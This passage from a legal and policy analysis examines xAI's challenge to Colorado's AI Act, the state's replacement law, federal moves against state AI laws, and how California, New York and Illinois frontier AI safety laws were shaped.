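Under the order, Attorney General Weiser may not open an investigation or start enforcement over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI must make that request, and amend its complaint if necessary, within 28 days after he adopts final rules.

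Under the first term, the attorney general cannot penalize companies for what they did before the cutoff, even if xAI loses. The start of enforcement therefore depends on when the rules become final and how quickly the judge decides.

Both terms also apply to "any legislation replacing or amending" the 2024 act, if the legislature passed that legislation in the same session. No such bill existed yet, so a federal court could not have heard a contested challenge to one, but Weiser could promise not to enforce it. Repeal of the 2024 act would normally have ended the case, but the parties agreed in advance that the case would carry over to the new law.

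It is less clear whom the order protects. Its ban on enforcement is not limited to xAI, but Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes the promise as one not to enforce the act against xAI. xAI's complaint asked for protection only for itself, and after Trump v. CASA a judge deciding a contested motion would probably not have extended that protection to its competitors. If the order does cover other companies, as its text appears to, the agreement gave the industry more than a victory in court was likely to.

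Weiser gave up little by agreeing. The act was due to take effect in nine weeks, and he had not written rules for it. According to StateScoop's *Colorado attorney general to delay enforcing AI law after xAI lawsuit* (2026), the parties told the court that he did not intend to begin rulemaking until the legislative session ended, or to enforce any version of the law until the rules were finished. He also avoided defending a law he had publicly criticized while running for governor.

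The agreement may have mattered more to the people negotiating the replacement. Before April 27, a deadlock in the legislature would have let the old act take effect on June 30, which gave business groups a reason to compromise and civil rights groups some leverage. After that date, a deadlock would have left in place a law that the state had promised not to enforce. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a group that advocates for civil rights, told StateScoop that the delay could harm Coloradans and that it was "well past time" for the protections to take effect.

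### The old law and the new one

On April 28, two weeks before the session ended, legislators still had not introduced a bill. State Representative Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the 2024 act, called this "par for the course" for a complicated subject and predicted a rewrite before June 30, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Polis signed the rewrite, Senate Bill 26-189, the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, on May 14.

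The table compares the 2024 act with the March draft and the law that replaced it. Deployers are businesses that use AI systems to make decisions about people.

| Provision | 2024 act | March 17 draft | 2026 act | Did xAI challenge it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of reasonable care against discrimination | Developers and deployers | Dropped | Dropped | Yes, for developers |
| Impact assessments | Deployers | Dropped | Dropped | No |
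| Risk-management programs | Deployers | Dropped | Dropped | No |
| Developers' disclosures | To customers, the public and the attorney general | Narrower | Narrower | Yes |
| Notices to consumers | Detailed, including a notice that they are dealing with AI | Notice at the point of interaction, explanation within 30 days of an adverse decision | Less detailed, with disclosures after an adverse outcome | Only the notice that they are dealing with AI |
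| Correcting data and human review | Yes, with human review where technically feasible | Yes | Yes, with human review when reasonable | No |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only | Attorney general only | Only the discretion that vague terms gave him |

The largest cuts were already in the March draft. xAI itself described the draft in its complaint as removing the duty to mitigate discrimination and narrowing what developers had to disclose. On the day Polis released the draft, Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Law to Target Transparency Under Gov. Polis Rewrite* (2026) reported that the draft would remove audit requirements and focus on notices. The draft also dropped the diversity exemption, which had no purpose without the duty to mitigate discrimination.

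xAI's claims are further evidence that ordinary lobbying over costs explains the cuts to impact assessments and risk-management programs better than the suit does. These requirements were among the most expensive parts of the old act, and they applied to deployers. xAI said that it was not a deployer and that only the rules for developers were at issue. The Justice Department did object to the monitoring that deployers had to do, but the working group had dropped those requirements more than five weeks earlier.

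The legislature also kept requirements that a state trying to defeat xAI's claims might have removed. The new act still requires developers and deployers to disclose information and keep records, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. xAI could still challenge those disclosures as compelled speech.

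The 2025 rewrites failed over liability, which remained under discussion into late April. The March draft would have made a developer liable for discrimination when a customer used its system as designed, and the customer liable if it altered the system or used it in an unintended way. Under the final law, both can face claims under the state's existing anti-discrimination laws when a covered system materially influences a decision, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Inside Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189*. Because xAI develops such a system, this is hardly a concession to the company.

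Colorado gave up the duty at the center of its original law, so some observers described the new text too generously when they saw the outcome as a correction, as in PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026). But legislators were still willing to regulate AI. In the same month, while the maker of a major chatbot was suing the state, they passed a separate law that requires chatbot operators to estimate users' ages and have protocols for responding to users at risk of suicide.

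### Where the case stands in December 2026

The new act requires the attorney general to adopt rules before it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. His office proposed rules on August 11, issued a revised draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. It does not appear to have adopted final rules by early December. Davis Polk, in *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026), interprets the act as taking effect on January 1 only if the rules are finished by then.

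At the hearing, technology, banking and other industry groups objected to the short time for compliance, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules, or else a grace period or staged deadlines. Weiser's office had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw objected that this statement would not bind the office later.

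That exchange is a reason to doubt that the April order protects every company in practice. If businesses were confident that it did, they would have less need to ask for a grace period, and Weiser would have less need to promise restraint. Neither side has asked the court to settle the question.

The rules may narrow the law further. Crenshaw acknowledged that the October draft made several changes industry had requested, but argued that its presumption about when a system "materially influences" a decision still went beyond the statute. If the rules interpreted that phrase more narrowly, the act would cover fewer systems.

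By November 16, when the Clearinghouse last updated the docket, xAI had not requested a preliminary injunction or amended its complaint. It did not have to, because its 28-day period starts only when the rules are final. If the attorney general adopts them on December 31, xAI will have until January 28. The new act will have been in effect for four weeks by then, but Colorado cannot enforce it against xAI until 14 days after a ruling.

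By that time Jena Griswold, the secretary of state, will have replaced Weiser as Colorado's attorney general. She won the office in November, according to Law360's *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold*. xAI sued Weiser in his official capacity, so the order will also bind her, but she can drop his informal promise to focus on the worst violations.

xAI also has a harder case to make against the new law. ArcaMax carried a report in March that the draft would not affect large language models such as ChatGPT. If the final rules treat general chatbots that way, xAI will have to base its standing on business customers who use Grok to make decisions. The equal protection claim has lost both of its main targets, the duty and the exemption. This is a bigger problem for the Justice Department, which brought no other claim. xAI's arguments about disclosure and interstate commerce could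 survive in an amended complaint.

### Did the suit force the change?

The argument for this view rests on timing. Legislators had failed to rewrite the act in both the regular and special sessions of 2025. They had not introduced the working group's draft when xAI sued, or even when Chung signed the order. Then they passed a replacement in about two weeks. In its note on the federal intervention, Jenner & Block had suggested that the suit might spur new efforts to amend or postpone the act.

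But legislators had to act by May 13 whether or not anyone sued, because their session ended that day and the old act was due to take effect on June 30. They had introduced the original act late in a session too. Earlier rewrites had failed over liability, but the working group had since agreed unanimously on a compromise on that subject. The governor and both sides of the working group supported a draft, so a bill in May was likely even without xAI's lawsuit.

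Federal pressure before the suit is harder to rule out. The working group finished its draft three months after the executive order, and its members knew that Colorado was a target. But the special-session bill that would have replaced most of the act with transparency rules came four months before the order, and Polis had objected to the act since the day he signed it.

If the suit affected the repeal at all, it probably sped up a retreat that Colorado's leaders had already agreed on. It may have made legislators less willing to let the session end without a bill, and the non-enforcement agreement probably strengthened business groups in the final negotiations. Neither effect is visible in the main provisions, which closely follow the March draft.

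The suit had a much clearer effect on enforcement. Without it, the attorney general could start enforcing the new act against xAI on January 1, 2027. Because of the April agreement, the state must wait until the court rules on a motion against the act, which xAI has not yet filed. Weiser agreed to this before the legislature had written the new act.

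## What has the federal government done against state AI laws?

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025). President Trump turned to federal agencies instead, and on December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed them to use their existing powers against state AI laws.

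A year later, the Justice Department had joined one company's suit against a state AI law and filed a statement supporting another suit. It does not appear to have filed any of its own. Most of the order's other tasks were late or unfinished.

### What the order told agencies to do

The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome" national framework for AI. According to the order, state laws create 50 different sets of rules, push companies to build ideological bias into their models, and sometimes regulate business in other states. It singles out only Colorado's law.

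| Task | Deadline | Legal force | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department creates a task force to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 | It can sue, but only a court can block a law | Created January 9; no known suit of its own |
| Commerce Department lists "onerous" state AI laws | March 11 | None by itself | Unpublished in late June; no sign of it since |
| Commerce denies the listed states some broadband money | March 11 | Binding as far as the broadband statute allows | Postponed; still not issued on September 30 |
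| All agencies consider AI conditions on other grants | None | Depends on the statute behind each grant | No known agreement with a state |
| Federal Trade Commission explains when consumer law overrides state AI laws | March 11 | A policy statement, which does not bind courts | Draft issued July 1; apparently not final |
| Federal Communications Commission considers a national disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | A final rule could preempt state law if Congress has given the agency that power | Deadline not triggered |
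| White House advisers draft a bill for Congress | None | None unless Congress passes it | Framework released in March |

### The litigation task force

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the AI Litigation Task Force a day early. Her memo to staff, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), gave it the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws that conflict with the president's policy. The memo repeated the order's legal grounds, mainly interstate commerce and preemption by existing federal regulations, but did not name a law to challenge.

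The task force had filed no suits as the March deadlines approached. Baker Botts (2026) attributed this partly to the order's sequence, in which the Commerce Department first identifies laws and refers them to the task force. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force* also treats a referral as the necessary first step, before a lawsuit and an injunction. But the order does not require the task force to wait for a referral, because it lets the task force challenge any state AI law that conflicts with the policy, "including, if appropriate," those on the Commerce list. The missing list therefore explains the delay only if the Justice Department chose to wait for it.

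The law firm Proskauer (2026) identified the Colorado intervention in April as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. The task force's role in the case is unclear. The department did not immediately respond when the news site Axios asked whether the case was part of the task force's work (*Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). The head of the department's Civil Rights Division announced the intervention. Bondi's memo had not listed that division among the task force's members, although it allowed her to add others. In August the department filed a statement of interest supporting xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI "nudification" technology (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026).

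The department has good reasons to join private suits rather than start its own. A company that sues has already shown how the law affects it and can argue claims that the government would rather not. In Colorado the department also had an automatic right to join. A suit based on interstate commerce would be riskier after the Supreme Court upheld California's pork law in 2023. A loss would also show legislators in every state that the threat was weaker than it looked, whereas they have to guess as long as the department has not brought its own suit.

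That uncertainty may not help the government for long. By April the missed deadlines were already raising doubts about how forcefully the administration could follow through, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026).

### The missing list and the broadband money

Several of the order's threats depend on the Commerce list. The list was supposed to identify laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that force companies to disclose information in ways that may violate the Constitution. The first category was aimed at laws like Colorado's. The second could include frontier AI safety laws, which rely heavily on disclosure.

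The Commerce Department had not published the list by June 22, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that litigates for free-market causes. It does not appear to have published it since. Without the list, the Federal Communications Commission has no deadline for considering a national disclosure standard. If Commerce had published on time, the commission would have had to open a proceeding on the standard by June 9. That proceeding could have produced the order's most direct challenge to frontier laws, though it is doubtful that Congress has given a communications regulator authority over what AI developers disclose.

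The list was also meant to decide which states would lose broadband money. In 2021 Congress created the $42 billion BEAD program to extend high-speed internet to places without it. About $21 billion remained after the first round of state plans. Under the order, Commerce must, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law," make states with listed laws ineligible for "non-deployment" funds, the part states could spend on things other than building networks.

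This threat works differently from a lawsuit because losing a grant adds to the cost of keeping a law even if the law is sure to survive in court. Divided evenly among the 56 states and territories in the program, $21 billion would be $375 million each, though actual shares vary widely and only some of the money is for other uses. In the earlier worked example, a state that could fall back on a narrow law did better by defending the strong one, by 65.4 to 60. Losing a grant worth more than 5.4 on that scale would reverse the choice. If the state thought it had a one-in-four chance of losing the money, the grant would have to be worth more than 21.6 to reverse it.

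But no state has had to make that choice yet. On March 6, Arielle Roth, who heads the Commerce agency running the program, said the agency needed more time to review comments, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). In June, she told a House subcommittee to expect guidance "this summer," according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026).

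The agency issued a notice on September 3, but it covered only a new round of construction for homes and businesses that earlier rounds had missed. Other uses would have to wait for later guidance, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). The article's account of the notice mentions no AI condition. At the end of September, six senators (three Democrats, two Republicans and an independent) were still asking for the guidance, according to *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026).

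The delay has also weakened the threat because even states with no AI law that the administration dislikes are waiting for the same money. Repealing a law would therefore not get a state paid any sooner. By late August, the agency had approved every state's main construction plan, including those of California and Illinois, which both have frontier AI laws.

The order's other grant provision is broader, directing all agencies to consider whether they may require states not to pass conflicting AI laws, or to sign "a binding agreement" not to enforce them while receiving the money. Such an agreement would be like Colorado's non-enforcement agreement, but it would not involve a lawsuit or a judge. However, agencies can attach only the conditions that Congress has authorized, and the order only directs them to find out which grants qualify.

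### The FTC's proposal

On July 1, 2026, almost four months late, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed its policy statement on AI accuracy. The agency enforces a federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, in Section 5 of the FTC Act. Its argument, as explained in Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), has four steps:

- AI companies lead users to expect accurate answers that serve the users' own goals.
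- A company that secretly steers its model toward another goal deceives them, which violates Section 5.
- Wanting to comply with a state law does not excuse the deception.
- Federal law therefore preempts a state law to the extent that it requires such steering.

The FTC's proposal named a Colorado ban on algorithmic discrimination that the legislature had already repealed, as Stateline's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) pointed out. But in the same proposal, the FTC also objects to the replacement law, which it says "poses many of the same concerns" (quoted in Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough*, 2026). Its concern is that developers can still be liable for discrimination when customers use their systems, which may lead developers to alter what the models produce.

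The preemption argument is weak against Colorado's new law. The FTC accepts that a company can avoid deceiving people by telling them clearly what its model aims to do. A company could then obey both the state and federal laws, so they would not directly conflict. Arnold & Porter suggests the FTC might instead argue that Colorado's law obstructs the federal one by pressuring developers to make changes that are hard to disclose fully. But the liability the FTC objects to comes from existing anti-discrimination law. If such pressure were enough for preemption, many ordinary civil rights laws could not apply to AI either.

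The FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Three advocacy groups that opposed the statement, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argued in their *Comments* (2026) that the FTC cannot displace state AI laws that Congress has left in place. The comment period closed on July 31, and the commission does not appear to have adopted a final version. The statement's Federal Register entry gives no effective date.

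Noah Kenney, an AI governance consultant, told Stateline that the proposal's real effect was "signaling and pressure, not legal preemption." Advice from the law firm Arnold & Porter supports his view, as it told clients to expect Colorado's new law to apply to them from January 1, 2027. The proposal could still discourage compliance, since a developer that adjusts its model to avoid liability in Colorado now has to consider the risk of an FTC investigation. Companies can also cite the proposal when they ask Colorado's attorney general for narrower rules.

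### Pressure on legislators

In February 2026 the White House reportedly sent Utah legislators a memo opposing HB 286, a Republican member's bill that would have required developers of the most capable models to publish public safety and child protection plans. The bill did not become law. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) describes pressure on Republican allies in Utah and Florida as one of the administration's three main tactics, along with the executive order and attempts at federal preemption. White House officials also called state legislators about their bills, according to Axios' April report on the missed deadlines.

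No one could have sued over HB 286 yet, because it was still a bill. A message from the White House can stop a bill at this stage without any legal argument. Utah's legislature meets for only 45 days a year, so leaders can end a bill's chances by not scheduling a vote. Republican leaders may want the president's help with other matters, or fear his opposition in a primary election. They can cite the order's threats to sue and withhold money, which are a more respectable reason to drop the bill than obedience to the president. Sending a message also carries almost no risk for the White House, while a lawsuit takes months of work and can end in a public defeat.

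The memo is therefore poor evidence about the effect of litigation. If legislators mainly feared losing in court, the threat should deter both parties about equally, because a federal judge would apply the same Constitution to Utah's law as to Illinois's. If party loyalty matters more, the threat should mainly deter Republicans. Illinois's Democratic legislature passed a stricter frontier law the same year, which fits the second explanation better. But two states are too few to settle the question, and Utah's bill might have failed anyway, since most bills do and Utah had narrowed its earlier AI law in 2025.

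HB 286 also shows that the order's exceptions offer states little protection. Under the order, the White House's proposal to Congress must not preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, data centers or the government's own use of AI. That limit applies only to the proposed legislation, so it does not stop the task force from challenging such a law or the White House from opposing a bill that includes protections for children.

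### Back to Congress, and a change of tone

In March 2026, the administration released its legislative framework, asking Congress to preempt state laws that conflict with its approach and to protect children, intellectual property and free speech. Technology companies and venture capitalists praised the framework, while legislators in the states with the strongest AI laws objected that it would stop those states from enforcing rules on safety and discrimination (Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026)).

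The bipartisan House draft that would ban state laws on AI development for three years met "withering criticism" from leading members of both parties in June, according to Fortune (2026), and has since stalled. The stalled draft matters more than the missed agency deadlines because Congress could settle the preemption question with a single valid statute. Democrats won control of Congress in November, so the next attempt will need their support.

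The administration was meanwhile paying more attention to the dangers of AI. It issued an executive order on frontier AI in June, with the first work due on July 2, according to The Framework Podcast (2026). In November the Justice Department set up a second task force, this one on the misuse of AI. Dille (2026) reported in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* that it will coordinate prosecutions and civil cases over AI and handle most of the department's dealings with the White House's Super Intelligence Force.

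The new task force can prosecute people who misuse AI, but the older one continues to oppose state laws meant to prevent misuse. On September 24, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to immediately establish a comprehensive framework for AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026). Within days, Todd Blanche, who had succeeded Bondi, said of new AI laws, "We don't need it" (Charles, *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*, 2026).

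The administration has also been inconsistent about which state laws it objects to. Fortune reported that the White House had said it would not target laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children. Two months later the Justice Department was supporting xAI against Minnesota's nudification ban.

### Did states stop passing AI laws?

The laws that states pass are better evidence of the federal threat's effect than the number of bills introduced, because introducing a bill takes little effort and most bills die in any year. In 2026 Connecticut passed a law on AI in employment that also regulates chatbots and protects whistleblowers at frontier developers. Colorado replaced its AI Act and passed a separate chatbot law, and Illinois passed its frontier law. On June 30, the day before the FTC issued its proposal, California enacted a requirement that public-school staff be human, and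 New Jersey enacted a ban on algorithmic rent-setting, according to The Framework Podcast.

Some states weakened or dropped AI legislation, but several did so before the order existed. Arnold & Porter lists Utah, which narrowed its disclosure rules in 2025, and Texas, which softened its bill that year so that discrimination claims require intent. Virginia's governor vetoed an AI bill in March 2025, calling it "burdensome" to industry. The federal threats began in December 2025, so they cannot explain any of these decisions. They are more likely to have influenced Virginia's legislators, who postponed most of their AI bills in February 2026 until 2027. Moehlecke's research on tobacco rules would predict such a delay from governments facing an untested legal threat, but legislators also postpone bills for many ordinary reasons.

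The threat may affect what states regulate more than whether they regulate. Tyler Thompson, a Denver lawyer who follows technology law, told Stateline he expected the legal fight to push states toward narrower subjects with bipartisan support, such as deepfakes, children's safety and companion chatbots. If he is right, states could pass as many AI laws as before but give up on broad rules against discrimination.

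## Were frontier AI safety laws weakened by fear of litigation?

Frontier AI safety bills lost most of their strictest provisions before the federal government began threatening to sue over state AI laws. California's governor vetoed a demanding bill in September 2024, and the state enacted a much milder one a year later. New York's governor was already rewriting her state's bill when President Trump signed the executive order threatening such lawsuits in December 2025. Illinois legislators passed the strictest of the three laws in 2026, while the order was in force and xAI was suing Colorado.

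That sequence does not rule out fear of litigation, because companies could sue without federal help and courts had already blocked other technology laws, including a California law requiring reports from social media companies in X Corp. v. Bonta (2024). The evidence has to come from the bill texts and from what officials and companies said about each cut.

### What the texts require

All of these texts cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which only the largest developers perform.

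| | SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | SB 53, California (2025) | RAISE Act, New York (as passed June 2025) | RAISE Act (as amended March 2026) | SB 315, Illinois (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further threshold | Over $100 million to train | Over $500 million in yearly revenue for the main duties | Over $100 million in computing costs | Over $500 million in yearly revenue for the main duties | Over $500 million in yearly revenue for most duties |
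| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Published safety plan | Yes, redacted | Yes | Yes, redacted | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audit | Yes | No | Accounts differ | No | Every year |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
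| Takes effect | Never | January 1, 2026 | Superseded | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety plans and audits a year later |

### California: from conduct to disclosure

SB 1047, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to have cybersecurity safeguards, a way to shut the whole system down and reasonable measures against critical harm before training a model. They would also have had to take steps against misuse by others, a duty that SB 53 lacks, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Penalties would have risen with the cost of a model's computing. For a model that used $1 billion of computing, a first violation could have brought a penalty of $100 million, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53.

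In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a risky setting. He did not mention lawsuits, and he wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted," which suggests that he did not fear a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause.

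Lobbying is the more likely unstated reason. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reported that the prospect of the bill passing set off an intense industry campaign against it. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it (Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024). KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reported that the bill also worried prominent Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi.

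After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how the state should regulate these models. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, and Wiener built SB 53 around it. The report explains much of the shift from regulating conduct to requiring disclosure, but not why legislators cut parts of SB 53 that September.

The best record of those cuts is *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It lists more than a dozen and states that they were made "to address opposition concerns." Legislators dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030. They lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. All of these changes save companies money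 or trouble, and none addresses an obvious constitutional objection. The experts' advice does not explain why legislators dropped the audits either, since their report had stressed independent evaluation.

A few of the other changes would also have helped the state in court. Legislators tightened several definitions, which reduces the risk of a vagueness claim. They protected false statements that a developer makes reasonably and in good faith. They also let developers send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, instead of publishing them. But industry objections could also explain these changes. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, had complained in a joint letter about trade secrets, subjective terms and fines for paperwork errors.

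The passages of the letter that the committee reproduced contain no constitutional argument and no threat to sue. The Computer & Communications Industry Association had already joined NetChoice in suing Florida and Texas over their social media laws, so the absence of both from these passages is some evidence that the industry was bargaining over costs.

### New York: a rewrite by the governor

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul waited until December to act on it. New York governors often sign a bill on the condition that legislators later pass agreed changes, known as chapter amendments. Hochul used this process to propose a new text.

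City & State (2025) reported that New York Governor Kathy Hochul's version replaced the whole bill, and described the changes as made at the behest of powerful AI developers. Her office at first treated this version as a final offer. Axios reported in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) that it removed the release ban and the duty to adopt detailed safety standards, and that companies had been urging her to follow SB 53 more closely.

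Hochul signed the act on December 19. The agreed changes had not yet passed, so she signed the June text, with its thresholds based on computing costs (National Law Review). The amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, cut the maximum penalties by 90% and moved oversight from the attorney general to a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

It is unclear whether the amendments also removed an audit requirement. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes an annual audit in the original act that the amendments dropped. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* places the audit in the bill as introduced, which would mean that legislators had removed it before the bill reached Hochul.

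Hochul's signing memorandum comes closer to a legal objection than Newsom's veto message does. She wrote that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). A company could make the same complaint in court as a vagueness claim, but businesses also want clear rules for reasons unrelated to the Constitution. Part of her remedy was to make developers publish safety frameworks that meet standard criteria (Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*, 2025). A governor worried about litigation would have had reason to avoid adding to what companies must publish.

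The wish for uniform rules is a better-supported explanation. Hochul's text follows California's closely, and the trade group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed it as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy." But uniformity alone does not explain why the rules became weaker, since California could have moved toward New York instead. California's SB 53 was already law, and companies also preferred it, so the case for uniformity and the lobbying both favored similar rules in New York.

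The effect of election spending is harder to assess. In November 2025 Leading the Future, a political committee backed by Andreessen Horowitz, said it would spend money to oppose Assembly Member Alex Bores, a sponsor of the act who was running for Congress. Bores wanted the stronger text, so the campaign against him does little to explain why Hochul wanted a weaker one.

The timing makes the federal order a poor explanation for Hochul's cuts to the bill. Axios described her rewrite on December 11, the day Trump signed the order. News outlets had published a draft of the order in November, so she may have expected it. But in the eight days between the order and her signature, the bill became stronger. Legislative leaders won back some of what she had cut, and the final text kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency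 bill*. When she signed, Hochul presented the law as a response to federal inaction.

### Drafting choices that also help in court

Several features of the new laws make them harder to challenge, whether or not legislators chose them for that reason.

SB 53 requires large developers to write and publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, and the state can fine them for breaking those plans. Because each company sets its own standard, the state does not have to define an acceptable risk. That leaves less room to argue that the rule is too vague or that it excessively burdens interstate commerce.

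There are also good policy reasons for requiring published frameworks. AEI defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. In a letter that the Assembly committee quoted, Anthropic backed SB 53 partly because it avoided the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Published frameworks suited experts, a leading developer and the state's lawyers, so their inclusion in a law is weak evidence of which group legislators had in mind.

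The $500 million revenue threshold also has legal advantages, since it leaves only a few companies with standing to challenge the main duties, and some of those supported the law. But the legislature's stated purpose was to avoid burdening smaller companies. The trade associations disliked the threshold, pointing out that a small developer such as China's DeepSeek could build a powerful model. It was therefore a poor way to appease the groups most likely to sue, though it may have kept startups from joining them.

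New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). This limit helps answer the complaint that a state is regulating business outside its borders, although any widely sold chatbot will meet the condition.

The clearest sign of anticipation is a clause that accepts compliance with a federal standard in place of the state's own. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies it to incident reporting, and it works in four steps:

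- The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to California's.
- A developer tells the office that it intends to follow the federal standard.
- The developer then complies with the state's reporting rules to the extent that it meets the federal ones. If it falls short, it violates California law.
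- If the federal standard becomes too weak, the office must withdraw the designation.

The clause weakens one preemption argument, because a company that can satisfy both governments with one report cannot easily claim that their rules conflict. It may also give federal policy more force than federal officials intended. If the office designated a voluntary federal guideline, the state could penalize a developer that chose to rely on the guideline and then failed to follow it.

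California seems to have been preparing for federal legislation more than for a lawsuit. *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025) describes the clause as a way to spare businesses "duplicative or conflicting requirements" if national standards were adopted. The clause would not protect SB 53 from a federal statute that expressly displaced it. The House draft of June 2026 would have done that, while requiring large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks under federal law, according to Law360.

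SB 53 also has a severability clause, which keeps the rest of the law in force if a court strikes down one provision. Many statutes have one, so it is weak evidence that legislators feared litigation. But it matters when a state decides whether to include a duty and defend it in court, because the state risks much less if it can lose that duty without losing the whole law.

### The free-speech risk in disclosure

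Replacing rules on conduct with rules on disclosure reduces some legal risks but increases the risk of a First Amendment challenge. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold 2026) explains that, since 2018, courts have made compelled disclosures harder for states to defend. It describes how companies defeated required warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate, two chemicals suspected of causing cancer. Because scientists disagreed about the danger, the warnings were not "uncontroversial," which the lenient Zauderer test requires them to be.

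In its analysis of SB 53, the Assembly committee acknowledged "considerable disagreement among experts" about how much risk rogue or deceptive AI poses. A company could quote that line in a complaint against the law, much as xAI quoted Colorado's attorney general in challenging his own state's law.

A requirement to publish summaries of risk assessments is more vulnerable to a legal challenge than a requirement to publish safety frameworks, which only describe a company's existing policies. The Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made online services report on risks to children, because it required them to "opine on" harmful content. SB 53 lets each developer decide how to assess its models, so the state does not dictate the conclusion, but it does choose the subject and define catastrophic risk.

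Illinois requires developers to publish a redacted audit report and a summary, including any compliance failures the auditor found. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may be warier of disclosures that undercut a company's message. An unfavorable audit would undercut that message.

A case about another California law may settle part of this. AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and xAI sued to block it on December 29, 2025. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal declined to block the law, but he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the Zauderer test and saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI could eventually win its speech claim. He treated the disclosures as commercial speech because they help people compare models. California might find that argument harder to make for SB 53, since reports on catastrophic risk inform the public and the government more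 than they help customers choose a chatbot.

xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, in what Swift (2026) called the first constitutional challenge to a state AI transparency law to reach a federal appeals court. A broad ruling could endanger SB 53 directly. It would not bind courts in New York or Illinois, though companies there would certainly cite it.

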